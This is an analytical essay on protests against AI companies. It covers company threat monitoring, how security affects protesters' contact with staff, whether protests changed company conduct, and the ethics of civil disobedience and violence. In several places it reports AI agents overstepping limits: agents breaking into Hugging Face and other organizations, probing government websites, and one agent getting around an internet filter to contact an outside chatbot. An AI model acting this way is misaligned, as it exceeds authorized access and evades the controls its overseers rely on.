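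Another manager said the goal was "predictive and preventative threat engagement." Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a phrase that appears in none of the quotes from Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* repeats the phrase to describe the advertised job.

The main example of a "pre-crime" report concerns a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights." Anthropic told the police but would not show them the full messages, citing internal policy. The man said he was joking, and police did not arrest him. Common Dreams dates the report to 2025, while Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* dates the messages to August 14, 2026, and the report to five days later. The phrase "pre-crime" fits this case poorly, because a threat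 to kill someone can itself be a crime. These accounts also do not identify the man as an activist.

Anthropic shared more in a later case, giving the FBI the messages and account information of a South Korean man who had threatened to blow up its headquarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Police searched his apartment on December 2, 2026, and found no explosives, and he too said he had been joking.

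Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sympathized with Anthropic over the rifle case because a company may be liable if it ignores a threat and someone gets hurt. But he expected AI companies to report too many people as they became more unpopular. If a company screened 1,000 activists, one of whom was dangerous, with a 90 percent chance of catching that person and a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, it would flag about 21 people, at most one of them dangerous. These numbers are invented, but as long as violence is rare, any such list will include more innocent people than dangerous ones.

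Following protest announcements is much less intrusive than screening people. Stop the AI Race publishes its routes, and Stop AI has announced blockades in advance, so a company can learn when protesters are coming by reading the groups' websites. Activists have more reason to worry if Anthropic keeps files on people who have threatened nobody, or passes their names to police. The published evidence does not show that it has done either, but Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by explaining what it means by tracking "activism."

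The authorities also monitor anti-AI activity. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes a bulletin that warned of destructive action offline. The bulletin came from a regional fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence. Gizmodo does not attribute the monitoring to an AI company.

### Contact with employees

Security measures can make it harder for protesters to reach the staff they hope to persuade, even when only one person is suspected of planning violence. An executive who leaves by a service entrance won't hear a speech at the front. Protesters can't easily recognize employees who have hidden their badges, and employees who have just been through a lockdown may not want to stop and talk.

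There is no count of conversations before and after security tightened, so the size of the effect is unknown. Working from home may matter more. Anthropic says in its job ads that it expects staff in the office at least 25 percent of the time. An employee who came in only that often, on random days, would have a 25 percent chance of being there for a one-day weekday protest, and a more than 99 percent chance of being there at least once during the 21 working days of Reichstadter's fast. A long fast or a regular picket should therefore reach many more employees than a single blockade, and a Saturday march will reach few of them at the office.

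Security guards are the people protesters most reliably meet at the companies' doors. In September 2026, the guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorized a strike in a separate dispute over their pay. Their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic responded by emailing its employees that it was best to work from home.

Protesters can still reach staff through the press, social media and former colleagues. Jacob Coxon's former coworkers at Anthropic could hear about his November speech outside the building without being inside. But a hunger striker whom employees walk past every morning is harder to ignore than a protest they read about.

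## Whether company conduct changed

AI companies changed several policies and public positions in ways that protesters had wanted. Protesters can reasonably claim some credit for only one of these changes, OpenAI's amendment of its Pentagon agreement, though the boycott and OpenAI's own staff probably had more influence than the protesters outside its building.

### A test for attribution

A change counts here as an effect of protest only if it came after the protest, it matches the demand, the decision can be traced to the protest, and the company would probably not have made the change otherwise. San Francisco's fee for commuter buses came soon after the first blockade but fails the last condition, because the city had already been working on it for months.

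The last condition matters most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that activists run 100 campaigns and 20 are strong enough to influence a company. The company makes the change they want after 18 of those 20, but also after 64 of the other 80, because accidents or new laws are pushing it the same way. Only 18 of the 82 campaigns followed by the change, or 22 percent, were strong enough to influence the company, so seeing the change barely raises the chance that a campaign worked above the original 20 percent. If the company had made the change after only 8 of the other 80, the figure would be 18 out of 26, or 69 percent.

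A company's stated reason for a change helps to trace it back to a protest but can mislead. Executives have a motive not to credit protesters, because doing so encourages more protests. Looking for such a link can also miss real effects, such as when a company drops a risky plan before anyone outside hears of it.

| Change | After the protest? | Matches the demand? | Traceable path? | Likely anyway? |
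|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hassabis's answer on a pause, January 2026 | Yes | Partly | Not established | Probably |
| OpenAI's amended Pentagon terms, March 2026 | After the boycott, before the main rally | Partly | Yes, through a wider backlash | Probably not |
| Support for the employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes | Partly | Possibly, through staff | Probably |
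| Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Not established | Probably |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release, August–September 2026 | Yes | Partly | No; OpenAI cited its own incidents and tests | Yes |

### Google DeepMind's safety report and Hassabis's answer

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes this as a breach of the promises Google made at the Seoul summit, which included openness about testing. Google published a report on April 16 and added a mention of outside testers on April 28, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The protest took place on June 30, so it can't have caused either step. Press criticism is a more likely cause, since Nolan and Kahn's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) pointed out the missing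 report a week before Google published one.

Besides a report, the protesters wanted Google to name the testers and government agencies involved, which it had not done by the time they gathered. PauseAI UK's members then emailed their MPs. On August 29, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. PauseAI clearly influenced those lawmakers, but mostly by email, and two months after the protest the lawmakers were still asking Google to clarify its commitment.

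In January 2026, after the hunger strike at Demis Hassabis's office, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his reply, "I think so," and his explanation that he was already on record with his hopes. He said it had "always" been his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

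Chang's question closely resembled the strikers' demand, and she may have taken it from them. If so, the strike helped get Hassabis to state his view in public, which is a smaller effect than changing it. Before traveling to Davos, where Chang interviewed him, he had also told a reporter that slower progress "may be a good thing," according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

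Hassabis made a more specific proposal in July. Semafor reported that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and that labs could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Stop the AI Race wants a promise to pause without waiting for such a finding. A group of researchers had also just published "Plan A," which includes a coordinated delay, so the marchers were not the only people proposing one to him.

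### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

The order of events over five days in 2026 separates the effects of the boycott from those of the street protests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | Sam Altman announces an agreement with the Pentagon |
| Saturday, February 28 | OpenAI publishes some of the terms; ChatGPT uninstalls jump; chalk messages appear outside its office |
| Monday, March 2 | A handful of people chalk more messages; OpenAI announces added terms |
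| Tuesday, March 3 | About three dozen people rally outside the office |

The largest of these street protests came a day after OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract, so it can't explain the change. The chalk messages came early enough and asked for roughly what OpenAI did. One on Saturday read "Please don't help the government spy on Americans," according to Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026). The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026) reported that someone wrote "Change the contract please" on Monday. But for Monday's message to have made the difference, OpenAI would have had to renegotiate with the Pentagon within hours.

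Customers reacted on a much larger scale. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, according to app data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). QuitGPT had already been urging people to leave, but some users surely left because of news of the deal, without having heard of the campaign.

OpenAI's staff objected too. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it."

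Axios' *Scoop* (2026) provides the best evidence that this criticism influenced the decision. Its sources said Altman approached a Pentagon official to rework the contract after a "widespread backlash" over surveillance. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI gave a milder reason, saying it had added the language to make its principles "as clear as possible." Altman admitted to employees that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy."

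OpenAI probably would not have changed the terms that weekend without the backlash. On Saturday it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI work, which suggests that it was not then planning to reopen the contract on Monday.

The change met part of QuitGPT's demand. The original terms restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information," which left the Pentagon free to analyze location or browsing data bought from brokers. The new terms prohibit deliberately tracking Americans with purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement, but noted that the change did not address autonomous weapons, the other half of the demand.

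Other experts doubted that even the surveillance terms would hold. The Atlantic reported that words like "intentionally" leave room for data that the military collects incidentally. Brad Carson, a former Army undersecretary, called the additions "vaporous things that seem good." The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messaging raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

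In a leaked memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees," Platformer reported. Amodei was a rival in the same negotiations and later apologized for the memo's tone. He wrote it before OpenAI amended the contract, so it is evidence that OpenAI worried about its staff, but not of why it made the change.

The March 3 rally could still have influenced any later safeguards. OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more of them later that week because the first additions had not reassured the public.

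### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies petitioned the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the petition. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement."

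The petition appeared about two weeks after the July march and partly matches the marchers' demand. The signatories asked for tools to coordinate a slowdown, such as ways to check who is complying. A conditional pause would need the same tools. Zvi stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Protesters had hoped to reach companies through their employees, and this is the only candidate change that clearly came through employees. But the signatories whose comments appear beside the petition gave reasons from their own work, and neither Dawn Song of Meta nor John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, mentioned a march. Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Schulman wanted people to know that others also saw a possible need for coordination.

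The petition also looks less like a revolt given who organized and signed it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Endorsing the petition is a small concession for a company whose own leaders signed it.

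The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave executives a more urgent reason than the protests to talk about slowing AI development. OpenAI had disclosed the incident a week earlier, and Altman was discussing it on a podcast when he suggested that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

Amodei went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him companies must improve their models more slowly: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

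Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

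The first step resembles the independent auditors that Stop the AI Race mentioned in March, and the other two resemble its demand that everyone slow down together. But Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Amodei also favored pacing, or even a full pause, that governments would enforce.

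One passage in the essay is strong evidence that the early protests did not persuade Amodei. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By his account, the protesters' argument was wrong when they first made it, and the technology has since changed. He has an interest in saying so, because otherwise he would have to admit that Anthropic spent three years on work it should have stopped.

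Critics suggested commercial motives for the timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a company in the lead has less to lose from a slower race. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto noted that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the share sale, but he thought the hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had prepared the public for it. The marches may also have helped prepare the public, though nobody has measured their effect.

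Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. According to Devor, Bloomberg had reported the day before the essay that Altman told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. A rival's offer addressed that worry more directly than a march could.

### The training pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 came closest to what the protesters wanted, because the company stopped some work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

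On September 20, an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

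About two dozen marchers set out from OpenAI's office on September 17, three days before the agent escaped. The escape explains OpenAI's pause better than the march does, even though the march came first. The marchers also wanted companies to stop together and stay stopped, whereas OpenAI stopped alone and meant to resume once it had better safeguards.

Other companies allow a rough comparison. Anthropic, a frequent target of protests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer after its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. Protesters have seldom gone to Meta, but Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If protest were the main cause of these decisions, Meta should have been less likely to delay a model. Security problems affected companies whether or not they faced protests.

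### Changes in the other direction

Any assessment of the protesters' influence should also count the changes they didn't want. In February 2026, five months after Guido Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside its office, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This moved Anthropic further from Reichstadter's demand that it stop regardless of what others did.

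Competition explains the new policy, and the summer's incidents help explain Amodei's essay seven months later, so neither shows whether the hunger strike worked or backfired. The two decisions suggest that Anthropic's position on pausing depends on its place in the race, since it loosened its promise when it worried about falling behind and asked for a general slowdown when it was ahead.

### What employees have said

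An employee's statement that a protest had changed their mind would be much better evidence of its effect than any sequence of dates. The published accounts discussed here support weaker conclusions. Michaël Trazzi said that some DeepMind staff backed his hunger strike, but that is his own account, and those staff may have agreed with him already.

Coxon is the clearest example of a researcher who left and then joined a protest. He accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September, KQED reported, and spoke outside its office two months later. His concerns led him to the protest, so his case does not show that protests create such concerns. A former employee who speaks at a protest may still influence former colleagues who would ignore a stranger.

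At OpenAI's office in March, people the Platformer reporter took to be employees walked in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact" while protesters chanted for them to quit. That could mean indifference or discomfort. Surveying staff about their views before and after a protest could distinguish between the two, especially if done anonymously.

### How other companies have responded to protest

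Research on older protests finds that they can lower a company's share price. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Around the time of a protest, the company's share price fell roughly 0.4 to 1 percent more than expected given how the rest of the market moved. The drop was larger if the protest concerned workers or consumers and received more news coverage, and smaller if the company had already been in the news a great deal.

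At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.7 trillion, a fall of that size would reduce its market value by $7 billion to $17 billion. The company itself would not lose that money, and the price might recover within days. Anthropic is also heavily covered, so its investors should learn little from a protest.

About a quarter of the boycotts in King's study, which covered 1990 to 2005, won a concession. Companies were more likely to give in if the boycott drew a lot of media attention, and more vulnerable if their sales or reputation had already been falling. OpenAI fit this pattern well in March 2026, when users were leaving and Claude was at the top of Apple's app chart. Google and Microsoft also made concessions on military contracts while their employees were protesting. At all three companies, people the company depended on were objecting to a particular contract.

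These studies have a selection problem beyond their reliance on newspaper reports. Activists pick companies they expect to give in, so protests at companies chosen for other reasons would probably succeed less often.

Anthropic's first day of trading shows how hard it is to measure protests' effect on its share price. Protesters blocked doors in San Francisco and New York while the shares fell from $111.50 to $97.17, about 13 percent. That is at least 13 times the typical effect King and Soule found, so nearly all of the fall must have had other causes. The shares also had no trading history from which to estimate a normal day's price change. A protest in 2027, on a day without other news about the company, would be a better test.

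## Whether breaking the law is justified

A protester can be guilty in court and still have been morally right to break the law. Chaining OpenAI's door in February 2025 was hard to justify under the strictest of three influential philosophical accounts. A short, nonviolent blockade is easier to justify under the other two.

### Rawls's conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls asks when citizens of a roughly just democracy may disobey its laws. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his best-known book, he describes civil disobedience as a conscientious appeal to the majority's sense of justice. He says protesters don't have to break the law they object to and might break another, such as a trespass law, instead.

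Rawls sets three main conditions for justified civil disobedience. The injustice must be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. Protesters must have made lawful appeals in good faith and failed, though they need not have tried every lawful option. If many groups have equally good cases, they should coordinate and hold back, because too much lawbreaking at once could weaken respect for a just constitution. Rawls treats openness, nonviolence and a willingness to accept the legal penalty as part of the definition of civil disobedience, partly because they help convince others that the protesters are sincere.

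| Rawls's requirement | The OpenAI blockade of February 2025 |
|---|---|
| A serious and clear injustice | Doubtful. Extinction would be serious, but people disagree about how likely it is |
| Lawful appeals tried without success | Partly met. Activists had held rallies since 2023 and SB 1047 had failed, but California legislators were still working on AI safety |
| Restraint | Met. Too few people were blockading AI companies to threaten public order |
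| Publicity | Met. Stop AI announced the blockade and carried it out in plain view |
| Nonviolence | Met, although a chained door could trap people in a fire |
| Acceptance of punishment | Mostly met. Wynd Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail but pleaded not guilty |

Kaufmyn's plea, which IBTimes UK reported, is a minor problem because philosophers disagree about whether accepting punishment requires pleading guilty, and a protester who defends the act in court may explain it better than one who does not.

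Stop AI's stated aim is harder to reconcile with Rawls. He writes that civil disobedience may "warn and admonish" but is not itself a threat, and he distinguishes it from militant obstruction, which tries to force a change. Stop AI says it wants to physically stop AI development, although one of its organizers has also described the blockades as a signal to the public. Chaining an office that was closed on a Saturday could hardly stop any research, though it could send a signal. The blockade was therefore closer to Rawls's idea of civil disobedience than Stop AI's stated aim suggests.

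### Brownlee and Delmas

Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, both defend broader accounts than Rawls's. For Brownlee, disobedience is conscientious if it expresses a sincere and serious conviction, and civil if the protester is trying to communicate with an audience. Protesters don't have to give advance notice, and they can act in secret if they take responsibility afterward, as Edward Snowden did when he leaked documents about government surveillance. But Brownlee thinks they should persuade people rather than coerce them.

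By that standard, the OpenAI blockade was civil disobedience to the extent that the protesters meant it as a message. Brownlee also argues that people have a moral right to civil disobedience, even when the act is unjustified. Someone who accepts that right could think Kaufmyn was wrong about AI, or wrong to help block the door, and still object to jailing her.

Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law can also create a duty to resist injustice. One of these is the Samaritan duty, which requires people to help others in serious danger if doing so would not burden them unreasonably. Delmas thinks the duty to resist can justify some "uncivil" acts, meaning covert, evasive, violent or offensive ones. The encyclopedia's examples of uncivil disobedience include leaks, sabotage and animal rescue. Each kind of uncivil act needs its own justification.

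The Samaritan duty fits Stop AI's argument because its members believe OpenAI is endangering everyone. If they are right, doing nothing would be hard to defend. But the duty requires doing something that might help, such as throwing a rope to a drowning child, so Stop AI's members would have to show that a blockade would help more than lobbying or lawful protest. Under Delmas's account, an employee who illegally leaked proof that a company was hiding a dangerous test result might have a stronger case than a protester who joined a blockade.

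### Objections to blockading an AI company

OpenAI is a private company, and training AI models is legal. According to *Civil Disobedience and Conscientious Objection*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that civil disobedience can target only government bodies. The article replies, citing Brownlee, that it can also target a corporation's lawful practices, and that people who do this are often criticizing the laws that allow those practices. Stop AI, for example, blocks OpenAI's doors but wants governments to ban AGI.

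Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for decades, gives another reason not to treat AI as OpenAI's private business. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he argues that a product that endangers only willing customers is a matter for them and the company, but that local governments should decide if it endangers people nearby, and countries need a treaty if it could kill people on the other side of the planet. On this view the public should have a say in what OpenAI builds, but Yudkowsky wants people to act through law.

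A more serious objection is that the harm from AI is uncertain. Rawls thinks citizens should normally leave disputes that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", such as those over tax policy, to the political process, as long as everyone's basic liberties are secure. Ronald Dworkin similarly rejected civil disobedience against nuclear weapons because it depended on judgments about policy rather than a basic principle of justice. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is arbitrary and that protesters should be free to pursue the common good. Their dispute is a close precedent for AI because the antinuclear activists were also trying to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened.

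The protesters' best reply is that imposing the risk is already an injustice. A man who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs the stranger even if the gun does not fire. Stuart Russell, who testified for Kaufmyn, similarly argued that letting private companies create substantial risks for profit is more unreasonable than protesting against them, IBTimes UK reported. But people regularly impose small risks on one another, for example by driving, so the reply works only if the risk from AI is large. Experts disagree about whether it is.

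Stop AI weakened its case by claiming that AGI would be more than 99 percent likely to cause extinction. In the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one sympathizer warned that even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to disown that figure. Another commenter pointed out that failures in semiconductor factories don't build up until everyone dies, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. A Stop AI organizer answered that factories need living workers, whereas an AI that could maintain itself would not need them. That difference is a reason to worry, but it does not come close to establishing 99 percent. The group does not need such a high figure, since it would be grave to impose even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone on people without their consent.

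Democratic channels were open, though slow. After the first attack on his home in April 2026, Sam Altman wrote that laws and norms should change democratically, even if that proved "messy and slower than we'd like." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed with the principle but noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047. Philosophy Talk's *Civil Disobedience* argues more generally that disobedience sometimes has to be a first resort, because courts may take too long to correct an injustice.

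Rawls allows protesters to stop making lawful appeals once the majority has proved immovable or apathetic. Polls suggest that most Americans already want slower AI development, so AI protesters complain instead that elected representatives have not delivered it. Some theorists of democracy defend civil disobedience in such cases, because it can put a neglected issue on the agenda and expose the influence of powerful interests. That defense was stronger in February 2025 than in November 2026, by which time a senator had called for a pause and the heads of two leading labs had called for slower development. Someone who expected superintelligence within a year or two could answer that there was also less time left to wait for a law.

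Blockades burden people who didn't choose to take part. Rawls said protesters must consider injury to third parties, and warned that interfering with other people's liberties can obscure the message. Martin Luther King Jr. thought appeals to conscience were not enough without disruption and some "constructive coercive power." Raz observed that a lawful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism, so the legality of a protest is a poor measure of its burden on others.

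The February 2025 blockade of OpenAI's office imposed little burden because the office was closed. But the police had offered the protesters the sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, so they need to explain what blocking the doorway added. The most plausible answer is that it led to arrests, which could bring news coverage and a trial. Sitting in the doorway would have been enough to get them arrested, and the chain mainly added a fire hazard. A weekday blockade would be harder to defend because it would also inconvenience receptionists and cleaners, who have no say in what OpenAI builds.

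Blockades are also unlikely to succeed. One common view is that only a high chance of doing good can justify the risk of encouraging further lawbreaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that civil disobedience can seem most justified when a situation looks hopeless, and that even a delay can help. For example, people who hug trees to hold up loggers protect the forest for as long as they stay.

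Yudkowsky argues that a delay is worth less with AI than with coal. Preventing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But if someone shut down 5 percent of AI research, other companies would carry on, and he expects that everyone would still die, only slightly later. He is arguing against violence, though the same reasoning applies to a blockade meant to physically stop OpenAI. A blockade meant to win support for a law binding every company has to be judged instead by its effect on the public, and experiments suggest that disruption usually makes people like the protesters less.

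PauseAI rejects lawbreaking mainly for this kind of practical reason. It writes that because people often dismiss its concerns, "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy." It also says its members should be open to being wrong about how to prevent the risks from AI, which suggests that evidence could change its position on lawbreaking.

### The argument from stakes

A defender of blockades might say that even a tiny chance of success is enough to justify them when everyone's life is at stake. The table multiplies the chance that an act prevents extinction by the roughly eight billion people alive.

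| Chance that the act prevents extinction | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

The arithmetic would easily justify a trespass, but it would also justify killing 79 people for a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction. If future generations count too, it would justify almost any act. For example, if extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, even a 1-in-8-billion chance of preventing it would be worth about 126 lives.

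An attack might also make extinction more likely, for example by discrediting the people trying to get a treaty. If it had a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction and a 2-in-100-million chance of causing it, it would on average cause 80 more deaths than it prevented. No evidence could show which chance was larger. Someone who expected advanced AI to cure diseases and save billions of lives could also use the same arithmetic to justify attacking the protesters.

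Even a person who trusted the numbers would have to compare the alternatives, because high stakes are a reason to choose the most effective act, which isn't necessarily the most extreme. If lobbying for a treaty had a 2-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction and hurt nobody, it would be better than an attack with half that chance.

Yudkowsky argues that being sure of a danger does not make a particular response work. He gives the example of a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. However certain the diagnosis, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer." He also criticizes people who conclude that AI can't cause extinction because the opposite belief might justify violence, since how dangerous AI is does not depend on what people might do about it.

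But the puppy example depends on violence being useless. A determined believer could insist that violence has a tiny chance of working and again multiply that chance by the stakes. Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that the research on this has publication bias, because academics are reluctant to write or approve a paper showing that violence works. The case against violence would be fragile if it depended only on which tactics work.

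### Limits on what a good cause can justify

Rights limit what protesters may do, however effective it would be. Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override the protection justice gives each person, so nobody may kill an AI researcher to improve everyone else's chances. Protesters rely on much the same principle when they say companies may not gamble with people's lives for AI's benefits, so they would contradict themselves by endangering a company's staff. Some philosophers think rights give way when a catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain, but a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing one would fall far short of that exception.

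A sit-in interferes with less important rights, such as a company's control of its property and its employees' freedom to use the door. A short delay is a small intrusion, and a good enough reason could outweigh it. Locking people inside a building would be much harder to justify.

People are also unreliable judges of their own cause. Rawls notes that an injured minority is tempted to think its claims are as strong as anyone else's, and that people find it hard to be sure even of their own motives. Suppose 100 groups each believe that only lawbreaking can prevent a disaster, and one of them is right. If they all turn to violence, 99 of them hurt people for nothing, whereas if they all hold sit-ins, the public puts up with 99 needless disruptions and gets one genuine warning. Society can tolerate mistaken sit-ins far more easily than mistaken violence.

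This limit applies to AI safety advocates as much as to anyone. In the post *You can't trust violence*, an advocate who warned AI companies about Sam Kirchner, the missing Stop AI co-founder, calls AI's unacceptable risks "simply a fact." A commenter replied that dangerous ideologies also treat their core beliefs as facts.

The post firmly opposes violence because its writer expects terrorism to discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. Protesters who used violence to demand a treaty would therefore make one harder to get. A blockade can also alienate people, but it gives a government much less reason to crack down.

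Like Stop AI, the post counts attacks on property as violence, because they can escalate and setting fire to a building can easily hurt someone. Delmas treats property damage as a separate category that needs its own assessment. Chaining a door shut with a chain that police can cut off is not violence under either approach. Smashing equipment in a data center would be violence under Stop AI's definition.

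Yudkowsky also argues that people can usually predict and avoid lawful force, even when it is unjust, for example by paying their taxes, but they can't avoid violence from strangers who each decide for themselves when it is necessary. This is why he can support a treaty that governments might enforce with an airstrike on an illegal data center, yet oppose an individual who attacks one. Zvi writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that most prominent people who warn about extinction also oppose private violence. After the first attack on Altman's home, the Future of Life Institute condemned intimidation as well as violence.

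An announced sit-in doesn't make anyone fear for their life, so Yudkowsky's argument counts against it much less. But it still breaks a rule that would mean little if everyone with a grievance ignored it. Rawls answers that protesters who act openly and accept the penalty show respect for the law as a whole. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt adds that officials who tried to excuse justified protesters would sometimes excuse unjustified ones by mistake, which is a reason to punish even the justified ones. The jury could therefore have been right to convict Kaufmyn even if she was right to sit down.

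These limits allow a brief sit-in that traps nobody and ends in peaceful arrests, though they do not show that one is worthwhile. They count against a campaign of repeated blockades that tries to shut a company down, because the burden on other people grows and a small group would be imposing its own policy.

### Disagreements about facts and about principle

PauseAI and Stop AI both want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and much of their disagreement over blockades is about facts. Better evidence could show whether disruption wins or loses support for a ban. Other factual questions are how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how soon it might do so, and whether governments will act in time, although the answers may come too late to help.

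Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two people could agree that OpenAI's work carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, but one might think no company may impose that risk without consent, while the other might accept it for the medical advances AI could bring. Brownlee and King could agree about what a blockade would achieve and still differ over whether protesters may coerce their opponents. If blockades were proven to win public support, PauseAI would lose its main practical objection to them, but Rawls's objection would remain, because he distinguishes forcing a company to stop from persuading the majority that it should.
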